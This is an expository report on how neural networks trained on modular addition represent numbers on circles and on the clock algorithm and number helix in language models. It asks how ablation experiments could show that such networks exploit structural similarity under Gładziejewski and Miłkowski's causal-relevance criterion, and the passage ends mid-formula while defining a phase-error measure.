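# Ablation and frequency interventions as tests of whether arithmetic networks exploit structural similarity

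## How trained networks add numbers using circles

Neural networks that learn to add often arrange numbers in circles. The arrangement appears in small networks trained only on an addition table, and a related one appears in large language models, which learn from ordinary text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside trained networks, have inferred a method of addition from these circles. The circles also interest philosophers of mind because they resemble the structure of arithmetic. On one family of theories, an inner state can represent something it resembles, provided the system's success depends on the resemblance. Experiments can partly test whether it does, usually by removing or altering the circular components of a network's activity and then measuring how well the network still adds.

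### Modular addition and the networks that learn it

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 is 14, and 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. The number at which counting starts again is called the modulus, usually written p. All inputs and sums are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, so the addition table has p × p entries, few enough for a researcher to check a network on every one. The network that later work cites most comes from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which set p at 113. Of the 12,769 possible sums, 30 percent were used for training and the rest for testing. One of them is 55 + 71, which is 126 in ordinary arithmetic and 13 modulo 113.

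A network works on vectors, which are lists of numbers, so each input must first be turned into one. The usual encoding here is a one-hot vector with p entries, all zero except for a 1 at the position of the input number. The one-hot vectors for 3 and 4 are exactly as far apart as those for 3 and 90, so this encoding contains no information about arithmetic, and any circle that appears later comes from training. An embedding, which is a table of learned values, then converts each one-hot vector into another vector, with 128 entries in the network of Nanda and colleagues.

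Hidden layers transform the result. Each hidden unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to it, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The values that flow through the network on a given input are its activations. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, also has attention layers, which move information from one position in the input to another. The network outputs a score, called a logit, for every possible answer. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer. It is zero when that probability is 1, and about 4.7 when the network spreads its probability evenly over 113 answers. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the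 loss.

Small networks often fit the training examples from such tables long before they can solve the rest. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported that a network could fit its training examples, perform at chance on all others for a long stretch of further training, and then improve until it solved the unseen examples perfectly. They named this effect grokking. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) write in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that it was discovered because a researcher went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the training sums soon reached 100 percent, while accuracy on the other sums stayed low until around the 10,000th pass through the data and then climbed to nearly 100 percent.

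The network changes gradually, even though the jump in test accuracy looks sudden. Nanda and colleagues found that the general method took shape between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, alongside the memorised answers. Test accuracy rose only afterwards, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, their networks did not grok. With enough training data, performance on seen and unseen sums improved together, without the delay. The end state matters for the study of circles because a network that solves all the sums must have some general method. One that had only memorised 3,800 sums would fail on the other 9,000.

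### Fourier components

Researchers found that method with Fourier analysis. Consider any function on the numbers 0 to p − 1, which is to say any list that assigns a value to each of them. One entry of the embedding is such a list, since it takes one value for the input 0, another for the input 1, and so on. When p is odd, every such list is the sum of a constant and a set of waves,

cos(2πkn/p) and sin(2πkn/p), for k = 1, 2, …, (p − 1)/2,

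each multiplied by some coefficient. Here n is the number and k is the frequency: how many full cycles the wave completes as n goes once through the range. The Fourier component at frequency k is the part of the list that the cosine and sine at that k make up together. It has a size, and it has a phase, which fixes where the wave peaks. For p = 7 there are three frequencies, and for p = 113 there are fifty-six. One constant and two coefficients per frequency come to p coefficients in all, so the Fourier description contains exactly what the original list contained.

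Most lists need many frequencies, and a list with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else needs all of them in equal amounts. It was therefore surprising that the embedding in Nanda and colleagues' network had appreciable size at only six of fifty-six frequencies. Later layers made significant use of five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the researchers called the key frequencies. Retraining the same design from other random starting points gave three or four key frequencies, which differed each time. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler design with a single layer of 512 hidden neurons and p = 23. Each neuron's weights followed one cosine wave almost exactly, and together the neurons covered all eleven frequencies.

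Plotting the cosine at frequency k on the horizontal axis and the sine on the vertical axis places each number n on a circle at the angle 2πkn/p. At frequency 1, the numbers go around the circle in their usual order. At frequency 2, with p = 7, each number n sits two places past n − 1, so the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3.

### The clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network gets from these circles to an answer, and later work has called the procedure the clock algorithm. Write w for 2πk/p, the angle that corresponds to a step of one at frequency k. The embedding first turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and hidden layers then combine the two numbers by the angle-sum identities from school trigonometry:

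cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

In geometric terms, the network turns through the angle for a and then through the angle for b. No separate step of division and remainder is necessary, because a full turn leads back to the start. The output weights then compare the result with each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

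For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this last step is a weighted sum, which is all that an output layer can compute. The network then adds these cosines over its key frequencies to get the logit for c. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, so every term in the sum is at its maximum when c equals a + b modulo p. If p is prime, this happens for no other c.

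The angle-sum identities require multiplication, which a weighted sum cannot do, so the network uses its non-linear parts to multiply. If a neuron adds x and y and squares the total, the result is x² + 2xy + y², which contains the product xy along with two unwanted terms. Real networks seldom compute squares, but Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons in their network behaved much like a polynomial of this kind, built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency. According to work by He and colleagues, the neurons at a given frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so most of the unwanted terms cancel when the output layer adds the neurons' outputs, while the useful terms reinforce one another.

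In a small example with p = 7, a = 4, b = 5 and the single frequency k = 1, one step is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees. The number 4 is at 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43, and the number 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The first identity gives a cosine of −0.22 for the sum, and the second gives a sine of 0.97. The point with these coordinates is at 102.9 degrees, two steps from 0 degrees, so the answer is 2. This is correct because 4 + 5 = 9, which is 7 + 2. The table shows each candidate's score at this frequency, at the other two frequencies available for p = 7, and in total.

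| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer already scores highest, but its neighbours 1 and 3 are only 0.38 behind. With all three frequencies, the lead grows to 3.5. Tripling the height of the single wave would have increased the lead only to about 1.1. The rest of the gain comes from combining frequencies that all score the right answer highest but give their next-highest scores to different wrong answers.

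At p = 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from its closest rival, which scores 0.998. Switching to another frequency does not help, because with a prime modulus every frequency gives the same set of scores in a different order. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap. In an example from Nanda and colleagues, a candidate 8 away from the right answer scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so the sum of the two rules it out. A candidate 16 away scores high at both, with 0.994 and 0.961, but falls to about −0.65 at frequency 52. A network with one frequency could still get every sum right in principle, but it would have to magnify tiny differences enormously to give the right answer a high probability. That would require large weights, which weight decay penalises.

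Some networks place numbers on circles but use a variant of this procedure, which Zhong and colleagues described in 2023 and called the pizza algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) gives a formula for it that multiplies the clock's score at frequency k by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are. With p = 7 and k = 1, the factor is 0.90 for 4 + 5 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, although both sums equal 2 modulo 7. Both algorithms start from the same circle, so finding a circle in the embedding does not show which one a network runs.

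### The number helix in language models

Language models learn from text and are not given a modulus, but Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a mechanism similar to the clock in three of them. The models were GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which correctly answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent of sums of two numbers below 100, respectively. Their activations represent a number by its position on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and along a straight line that runs from small numbers to large. A circle combined with a line gives a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with several circles a generalized helix. The periods suit decimal notation. The circle of period 10 tracks the last digit, and the circle of period 2 tracks whether the number is even. They propose that the models add by rotating along these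 circles, much as the small networks do. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama also uses periods such as 2, 5 and 10 to represent intermediate sums about hours, months and weekdays, even though those cycles have lengths of 24, 12 and 7.

### Ablation and activation patching

Two kinds of experiment test whether a network uses a component found in it. Ablation removes the component and leaves the rest of the network running. The experimenter may set the component to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on an unrelated input. If performance collapses, the network needed something that the component carried. If performance doesn't change, the network can do without the component, at least while everything else stays in place. The experimenter can also do the reverse and delete everything except the component, to see whether it is enough for the network to perform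 well. Nanda and colleagues ran both versions on their key frequencies.

The experimenter chooses which component to ablate. It can be a neuron, a whole layer or a single frequency. Fourier analysis makes it possible to subtract the wave at one frequency, such as 35, from a set of activations and put the remainder back. When numbers are evenly spaced around a circle, their average position is the centre, so replacing each position with the average moves every number to the same spot.

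Activation patching replaces a component's activations with those from a different run. For example, an experimenter gives a language model the prompt "23 + 45 =" and stores its activations at the first number. The experimenter then runs the model on "71 + 45 =" and overwrites the activations at the first number with the stored ones. If the logit for 68, the answer to the first sum, rises, the stored activations carried information about 23 in a form that the later layers could use. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured this rise and averaged it over 100 pairs of prompts. They also inserted activations calculated from the helix alone, to test whether the helix captures the information the model uses.

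### When a resemblance is idle

In modular addition, each number corresponds to a point on a circle, and adding 1 corresponds to a turn through a fixed angle. The last point is next to the first, just as p − 1 is followed by 0. Relations among the points therefore mirror relations among the numbers. Philosophers call such a match a structural similarity or correspondence, and most agree that it is not enough by itself to make something a representation, because some match can always be found between two collections of the same size, given enough freedom in choosing which relations to compare. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), the philosopher Shea adds that even a clear match often plays no part in how a system uses its representations.

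Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reports an example from Shea about the colour of brain cells. Suppose that neurons differ slightly in hue. One could then pair the neurons in someone's head with things in that person's surroundings so that differences in hue mirror some relation among those things. The resemblance would be real, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's hue, so changing the hues would not affect thought or behaviour.

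In Williams's second example, the brain does respond to the structure. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may well process the distances between its activity patterns, so that disturbing them would affect the frog, but their similarity to the distances between asteroids would still explain nothing about how the frog catches flies.

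Arithmetic also has something close to a resemblance that the network does not use. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the number embeddings of many language models and found Fourier components with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every one. They found the same components in a plain count of how often each number occurs in a body of text, which involves no network. They then trained several networks on the same text and tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's remainder, such as its last digit, from the embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 for the last digit with a transformer's embedding. With the embedding of an LSTM, an older type of network, it stayed at chance, although the LSTM's period-10 component was larger than the transformer's. That component shows only that numbers ending in 3, for example,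 differ on average from numbers ending in 4. The two groups can still overlap, and in the LSTM other variation swamped the difference.

Fu and colleagues count the work of Nanda and colleagues among studies that inferred modular structure from Fourier spectra. This criticism is only partly fair, because Nanda and colleagues treated periodicity as suggestive and went on to trace the computation and ablate frequencies. The test used by Fu and colleagues is also limited, because the network's later layers may not use the information that a classifier can read from an embedding.

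An addition network may need the activations that form a circle without using their circular arrangement. Later layers might treat the 113 points as separate labels and look up the answer for each pair. Any other arrangement of distinct points would then work as well, once those layers had adjusted to it. Does the network add correctly because its representations of numbers form a circle, matching the structure of modular arithmetic, or only because each number has a distinct representation?

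## The causal-relevance criterion of Gładziejewski and Miłkowski

An experiment can show that a network's success depends on a circle only if that dependence is defined. The philosophers Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) proposed in *Structural representations* that a system exploits a structural similarity when the degree of similarity between vehicle and target causally affects how well the system does its task. The vehicle is the internal state that represents, here a pattern of activations or weights. The target is what it represents, here the numbers and the relations of addition among them.

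Resemblances are easy to find, so other philosophers had suggested counting only the similarities that a system exploits. But Gładziejewski and Miłkowski knew of no detailed account of what exploiting a similarity involves. One suggestion was that a similarity counts when we have to mention it to understand why the system succeeds. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski wanted a claim about causes, and they thought this suggestion left too much open because a description can be useful without being literally true.

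### Similarity as a cause of success

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski model their criterion on ordinary maps. How well a map fits the town helps to explain whether a walker who uses it reaches the station or gets lost. They hold that the same is true of maps inside a brain or a machine, even though nobody reads them.

An inner map has no reader whose plans could succeed or fail, so Gładziejewski and Miłkowski define success in terms of mechanisms. A mechanism is a set of organised parts that together give a system some capacity, and the function of a part is whatever it contributes to that capacity. The heart's function in circulation is to pump blood, although it also makes a noise. An inner map likewise contributes to a capacity such as navigation, and success is how well the mechanism delivers that capacity. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski accept any scientifically respectable measure of success,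 such as how often an animal reaches a certain level of performance. For a network that adds, accuracy and loss are the obvious choices.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also had to decide what counts as the vehicle. A map represents a town, but one could also say that each symbol on it represents a building. They choose the whole map, because similarity is a relation between whole structures. In a network trained on modular addition, the vehicle is then the arrangement of all 113 points, since a single point, such as the one for 55, has no arrangement that could resemble anything.

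### Woodward's condition and the limits on interventions

For causal relevance, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski rely on the philosopher James Woodward, who explains causes by what would happen if someone intervened. On their version of his condition, which they label (M), a variable X causes a variable Y if and only if, in some background circumstances, an intervention that changed X and no other variable would change Y. "No other variable" needs a charitable reading, since Y itself has to change. Other variables may change too, as long as they do so because X did.

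Not every manipulation counts as an intervention in this sense. *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists four conditions from work by Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock:

- M1: The intervention alone sets the value of X, so X no longer responds to its usual causes.
- M2: The intervention does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- M3: Nothing that causes the intervention also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
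- M4: The intervention leaves Y's other causes as they were, except those on the path that leads from the intervention through X to Y.

A drug trial can violate M2 if receiving a pill encourages patients and this helps them recover, because recovery will then follow the treatment even when the drug itself does nothing. A barometer can illustrate M3. If an experimenter checks the air pressure and sets the barometer's dial to match, the dial will still predict the weather because its setting depends on the air pressure, even though moving the dial has no effect on the weather.

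Ablation is a manipulation of this kind and can go wrong in the same ways. If deleting a circle from a network's activations also makes the activations much smaller overall, and later layers respond to their size, accuracy may fall for a reason unrelated to the circle. In the same entry, the effect of X is the difference between the values Y takes under two settings of X in given circumstances. When causes do not simply add up, that difference depends on the values of the other causes. Deleting one frequency from an intact network may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, while deleting it after several others have gone may reduce accuracy a great deal.

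Condition (M) by itself requires only that one intervention, in one set of circumstances, make some difference to Y. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski require considerably more.

### Degrees of similarity and the rat's map

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski apply (M) by taking X to be the degree of similarity between vehicle and target, and Y to be the degree of success. X can range from no similarity to a complete match in structure, because a vehicle may preserve many of the target's relations or only a few. They claim that similarity causes success only if interventions on X change Y systematically, so that raising X raises Y and lowering X lowers it.

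They add that this holds only within a limited range. Beyond some point, more similarity brings no further success and may even reduce it. A useful map leaves out most of the territory. An inner model that copied its target in every detail would take too much time and computation, and a statistical model that fitted past data too closely would predict new data badly.

The qualification is reasonable, but it makes half of the claim hard to test. If an experimenter improves the match in a well-trained system and performance does not change, the system may already be performing as well as it can. Williams describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues that seems to have run into this problem. They trained a probe, a simple model that estimates a city's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations. They then pushed the activations towards or away from the values that the probe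 associated with the city's true position. Pushing them away made the language model much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing them closer helped only slightly, and Chen and colleagues suspected that the model was already performing near its best. They may be right, but the same asymmetry would appear if the push away had damaged the activations. A network with 100 percent accuracy cannot improve on that measure, although its loss can still fall.

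Gładziejewski and Miłkowski illustrate their claim with an imagined experiment on rats. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires most when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for nearby places tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity mirrors the distances between places. But according to Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, two place cells that are next to each other in the tissue are no more likely to stand for nearby places than any other two.

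Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine an experiment in which a rat runs a maze that it has already learned, with no reliable landmarks outside the maze. The experimenter alters which place cells are active together, so that the rat's inner map fits the maze less well by a known amount. If the rat exploits the similarity, its success at finding food should fall in proportion to the loss of fit. They also require that the procedure affect performance only insofar as it is an intervention on "similarity as such", so a failure caused by drowsiness from the procedure would not count as evidence that the rat exploits the similarity.

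### Action and success

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski themselves raise an objection to that last condition. The experimenter changes the rat's brain, and the brain state's resemblance to the maze does not itself act on the neurons. It would therefore be simpler to say that the structure of the brain state causes the rat's success or failure, and to leave the resemblance out.

Their reply separates what a system does from whether it succeeds. The structure of the hippocampal map affects the rat's behaviour, and they accept that the map alone may explain which way the rat turns. But whether that turn leads to food also depends on the maze. A change to the map that ruins the rat's performance in one maze could do no harm if the maze changed to match, and could improve performance in another maze. Suppose a rat has learned two mazes, A and B, and an experimenter can activate either map at will.

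| | Rat in maze A | Rat in maze B |
|---|---|---|
| Map of A active | Finds food | Gets lost |
| Map of B active | Gets lost | Finds food |

Neither map is better across the two mazes. Knowing only which map is active lets us predict the rat's turns but not whether it will eat. To predict success in all four cases, it is enough to know whether the map matches the maze.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski connect this with two standards that Woodward sets for causal claims. A causal relation should be systematic, so that one can say which values of X go with which values of Y, and stable, so that it holds across many background conditions. They argue that if X is the structure of the map alone, its relation to success is neither, because the same structure leads to food in one maze and not in another. If X is the similarity between map and maze, greater similarity goes with greater success, and a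 change of maze cannot upset the relation because the maze already enters into the value of X. Similarity still helps only while the rest of the mechanism works properly (a rat that cannot walk gains nothing from an accurate map), as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski acknowledge in a footnote.

### Can an intervention change similarity itself?

The reply shows that the map alone does not determine whether the rat succeeds. It is less clear that this makes similarity a separate cause. A critic can accept the table and still say that success has two causes, the structure of the map and the structure of the maze, and that "similarity" is a name for how they combine.

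One point in favour of similarity is that it yields a testable prediction that does not follow merely from saying that two causes interact. If success depends on the degree of match, any two pairings of map and maze that match equally well should lead to about the same success, however different the maps and mazes are. If two distortions reduce the match equally but only one harms the rat's performance, the measure of similarity was wrong. It may have included relations irrelevant to the task, such as the length of a corridor that the rat never enters. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski allow for this when they speak of the map's fit with the relevant part of the environment.

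Woodward's limits on interventions create another difficulty. Similarity supervenes on the structures of the vehicle and the target, which means that it cannot change unless one of them does, just as the average of a list cannot change unless some number in the list does. Yet M4 requires the experimenter to leave Y's other causes alone, and the structure of the map is surely one of the causes of the rat's success. Read strictly, M4 would then rule out every intervention on similarity, because holding the map and the maze fixed also holds their similarity fixed.

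The problem is much wider than this case. Mental states supervene on brain states, and according to the causal exclusion argument, the brain states therefore leave the mental states nothing to cause. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that the standard versions of this argument make mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, report that several authors have challenged the interventionist defence of mental causation. They construct what they consider the strongest form of the challenge and then propose a way to overcome it in principle.

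*Causation and Manipulability* suggests that an intervention may be physically impossible as long as we can describe it coherently and work out from the description what would follow. Changing the similarity between vehicle and target while both structures stay the same does not meet even this standard, so it would be unreasonable to demand it of the rat experiment or of any experiment on a network. "Similarity as such" has to mean something weaker: success changes when the fit changes, however the experimenter changed it, and does not change when the fit stays the same. An experimenter can alter the vehicle, the target, or both together so that they still match. The combined change is especially informative because an explanation that mentions only the vehicle gives no reason to expect success to survive it.

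The reply to the objection is harder to apply to arithmetic than to navigation, because a rat can meet many mazes but the sums modulo 113 are always the same. While the target stays fixed, each possible structure of the vehicle has just one degree of similarity to it, so the structure predicts success as systematically and stably as the similarity does. The reply therefore applies to an arithmetic network only if researchers can vary what counts as a right answer.

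### The thermostat

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also answer sceptics who deny that structural representations differ from detectors. A detector is useful because its states reliably correlate with certain conditions, however those states relate to one another. One part of their answer is that a structural representation is partly under internal control. The other concerns structure, and they explain it with a thermostat.

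The thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes and switches a furnace on or off. The strip's shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 34 °C than to its shape at 17 °C, so relations among the shapes mirror relations among the temperatures. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the thermostat could still work if this pattern were broken and the strip's shape at 33 °C were closer to its shape at 17 °C. The temperature of 33 °C would still have to cause the new shape, and that shape would have to put the furnace into a state that suits 33 °C, but the new shape's resemblance to other shapes wouldn't matter. The original similarity between shapes and temperatures was therefore real but didn't help the thermostat work. A map, by contrast, is useless once the relations among its parts no longer fit the territory.

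Artiga turns this reasoning into a test, which he traces to Gładziejewski and Miłkowski and to Shea. If strengthening the correspondence between two sets of relations makes a system more likely to perform its function, and weakening it makes the system less likely to, there is some evidence that the system uses the correspondence. Artiga applies the test to a cell in a cricket's ear that responds to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when it is on than when it is off. A drug that raised the ratio to 100 would change the relation between the two states, but the cricket would escape just as often as long as the cell was still on when ultrasound was present and off when it was absent.

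Artiga's example of a light-sensitive cell is closer to the case of numbers on a circle, because the cell has many states in a definite order. Each light intensity has its own firing rate, and the order of the rates mirrors the order of the intensities. Yet one could describe everything the cell does by listing each intensity, its firing rate and the effect of that rate on the rest of the system, without mentioning any relation between the rates. He concludes that the rates could change places freely, as long as each intensity still had its own. The 113 points in an addition network might also be entries in such a list.

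Artiga says something similar about neural networks. Several philosophers have pointed out that a network's states can mirror the structure of its subject matter. Artiga thinks they still have to show that the network performs worse when someone weakens the correspondence between relations but keeps the correspondence between individual items. He does not claim that this is impossible.

In all these cases, the outcome depends on what happens downstream. If someone scrambled the shapes of a real thermostat's strip and left the switch as it was, the furnace would come on at the wrong times, even though the strip is only a detector. The imagined thermostat keeps working because Gładziejewski and Miłkowski stipulate that each new shape has the right effect on the furnace. Researchers who scramble a network's states must decide whether to retrain the read-out, the later part of the network that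 turns the circular states into an answer. If they leave it alone, accuracy may fall simply because the read-out receives unfamiliar inputs. If they retrain it, accuracy may recover because the read-out has learned a list, even if the original network did use the circle. A fair version of the test has to deal with both possibilities.

### Causal sensitivity and success relevance

Williams divides exploitation into two questions. The causal sensitivity question is whether later processing responds to the relations among the internal states. The success relevance question is whether success depends on how well those relations correspond to something outside the system. Of the two earlier examples, the hue of neurons fails causal sensitivity because nothing in the brain responds to it, and the frog fails success relevance because its success has nothing to do with the asteroids.

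The division comes from Shea, who holds that a system exploits a correspondence only if the relations among its inner states affect later computation or behaviour. As Artiga sets out this view, some component of the system has to respond to the relation itself, and its response has to help explain how the system does its task. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski do not require such a component, and Artiga describes a case in which this matters. Bees learn to associate the colour of flowers with nectar. Suppose a child paints every flower in a garden pink, and the bees nearby learn to look for pink. When the paint disappears, they can no longer find food reliably, while bees near a field of sunflowers, which have learned to look for yellow, still can. The bees do better the more closely a learned connection fits a lasting link in the world, so they pass the test of strengthening and weakening. But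 probably nothing in the bee registers how strong the connection is, so they do not meet Shea's stricter condition.

Evidence about sensitivity has to concern relations, and much of the evidence from language models does not. Williams points out that Meng and colleagues (2022) traced the effects of changing particular activations but did not examine relations between activations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick came closer. They found that when a language model answers a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers add a vector to the model's activations that changes the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model was processing "China" produced "Beijing". This suggests that the model uses a constant offset between countries and capitals, which is a relation between points. However, the added vector made no difference in 37 percent of cases.

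Success relevance is harder to establish, because the same inner structure may correspond to several things at once. A language model's states might mirror the relation between countries and their capitals, or how often the names occur together in text. The two structures differ in places, since writers may well mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra. Williams proposes adjusting the model's activations to tighten one correspondence at a time. The model should be exploiting the correspondence that improves performance more when tightened.

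Applying this test requires knowing what counts as good performance, which Williams determines from how the model was trained. Suppose that Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model trained only to predict the next word would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", the most likely continuation, but a model also trained to give true answers would fail. Williams therefore criticises Chen and colleagues for scoring their models against geographical facts when training had rewarded only likely text. They also altered only one of the possible correspondences. A network trained on modular addition avoids the scoring problem, because its loss depends directly on whether it gives the right sum.

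Passing every test of this kind might not convince everyone that a system contains a representation. Artiga finds it plausible that structural correspondences are causally relevant to success, but doubts that using one makes something a representation. He suspects that other features matter more, such as the ability to use an inner state when its target is absent. That doubt does not affect the criterion as a test of whether a network exploits a similarity.

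### Five requirements

The five requirements below come from Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's claim about degrees of similarity, Woodward's limits on interventions, the distinction between action and success, and the thermostat example. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski do not give a checklist for experiments, so the selection and numbering are this report's own. Each item includes what an ablation would have to show in a network that adds.

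1. Changing the vehicle's structure changes success. This is condition (M) in its simplest form. Removing the circular components has to lower accuracy or raise the loss. If it does neither, the requirement is not met, though the network may have a spare copy of the same structure elsewhere.

2. The effect is graded and runs in both directions. Deleting a component outright compares only two values of X. The experimenter has to reduce the similarity in steps and show that the loss rises with each step, and then show that improving the match lowers the loss, unless the network is already at the top of its range. Shrinking a circle to half its radius is not an obvious way to halve the similarity, because a smaller circle has the same shape. Moving the points out of place by larger and larger amounts would be a clearer series.

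3. The effect travels by no other causal route. The ablation has to do its harm by changing the arrangement of the numbers. It must not do so by changing the overall size of the activations, for example, or by giving later layers inputs unlike any that they met in training. One useful comparison is to remove an equally large component that has no circular structure. This plays the part of the placebo in a drug trial, and it should do much less harm.

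4. The effect depends on the match with the target. A fall in accuracy is weak evidence here. If a network gets every sum right and each sum has one right answer among 113, then any change in its answers is a mistake, so a change in action and a loss of success look exactly alike. The ablation would have to show that the harm follows the fit with addition. Changes of equal size that preserve the fit should do no harm, or a changed structure should succeed once the right answers change to suit it.

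5. Breaking the structure does harm even when each item stays distinguishable. This is the lesson of the thermostat. Setting a circle to zero or to its mean removes the differences between the numbers along with their order. If the network has several circles, deleting one leaves the numbers distinct on the others, but it also leaves less separation between them, and either change could explain the errors. To meet this requirement, an experimenter would have to keep 113 distinct states, disturb only the relations among them, and show that the resulting errors do not come merely from a read-out that expects the old positions.

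## Specifying the structure, the target and the measure of similarity

Before changing a network, an experimenter has to decide which relations the circle should preserve, how to measure the match, and what counts as success. All five requirements depend on these decisions, and saying that a network resembles arithmetic doesn't settle any of them. An experimenter who decides after seeing the results will almost certainly find some resemblance that fell along with accuracy.

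When Newman raised the same problem against Bertrand Russell's structuralism, Russell replied by distinguishing relevant similarities from accidental ones, according to *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*. For a network that adds, the relevant relations are the ones that matter for computing sums.

### Which relation, and which arithmetic

A circle might preserve nearness, differences or addition. In terms of nearness, 3 is closer to 4 than to 90. The pairs (3, 7) and (5, 9) have the same difference because the numbers in each pair are 4 apart. Addition is a three-place relation that holds among a, b and c when a + b = c modulo p.

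Of these, a circle preserves addition and differences, but usually not nearness. A circle of frequency k has p evenly spaced places, numbered from 0, and puts the number a at place ka, counted modulo p. Since ka + kb = k(a + b), turning through the angle for a and then the angle for b leads to the place for a + b, whatever k is. Differences are preserved because ka − kb = k(a − b). The numbers next to 0, however, depend on k. With p = 113, they are 1 and 112 at frequency 1. At frequency 14 they are 8 and 105, because 14 × 8 = 112, one place short of a full turn, and at frequency 35 they are 42 and 71.

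McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, relabelled the numbers so that a wave of any frequency became a wave of frequency 1. Neurons from networks with different designs and frequencies then looked much alike. A measure based on the usual order of the numbers would not capture this similarity, and would give a much higher score to a circle of frequency 1 than to one of frequency 14, although both work equally well for addition.

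Preserving sums requires slightly more than preserving differences. Rotating the whole circle by δ places leaves every difference unchanged but shifts every sum by 2δ, so the answers are wrong unless the answer circle, which sits in the output weights, also turns by 2δ. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) proved in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* that the only relabellings that keep every entry in the modular addition table correct replace each input x with kx + δ and each answer x with kx + 2δ. For p = 113 there are 12,656 such relabellings. Therefore only the connections to input and output symbols, not the structure of addition, can determine which state stands for 5.

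Riemenschneider and Frank also trained single networks on two "languages", each with its own symbols for the same 113 numbers. Two reasonable measures of similarity gave opposite results. The main directions along which the answer states varied nearly coincided across the languages, with an overlap of 0.944, against 0.211 for random directions. But the two languages' states for the same answer pointed in unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.015, where 1 would mean the same direction. The cosine rose to 0.843 when the networks also had to pick the larger of two numbers. That task depends on the ordinary order of the numbers, which is part of the target structure only if the training task requires it.

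For language models, it is less obvious which arithmetic is the target. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums up to 999, with each number as a single token (the unit in which a model reads text). Such sums are correct both modulo 1000 and modulo 1111, and the circular structure that the models learned varied with the training algorithm and the random starting point. When the numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit tokens, every output token had to be a sum modulo 1000, apart from a carry. Clear structure at periods 2, 5 and 10 then appeared under both training algorithms. A circle of period 10 puts 5 and 15 in the same place, so it cannot match ordinary addition by itself, and an experimenter who tests one should name the addition of last digits as its target.

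### Measuring the match

One simple graded measure of X, the similarity, is the average phase error. Let θ(n) be the angle at which the network's activations place the number n, and let

e(n) = θ(n) − 360° × kn/p − θ₀,

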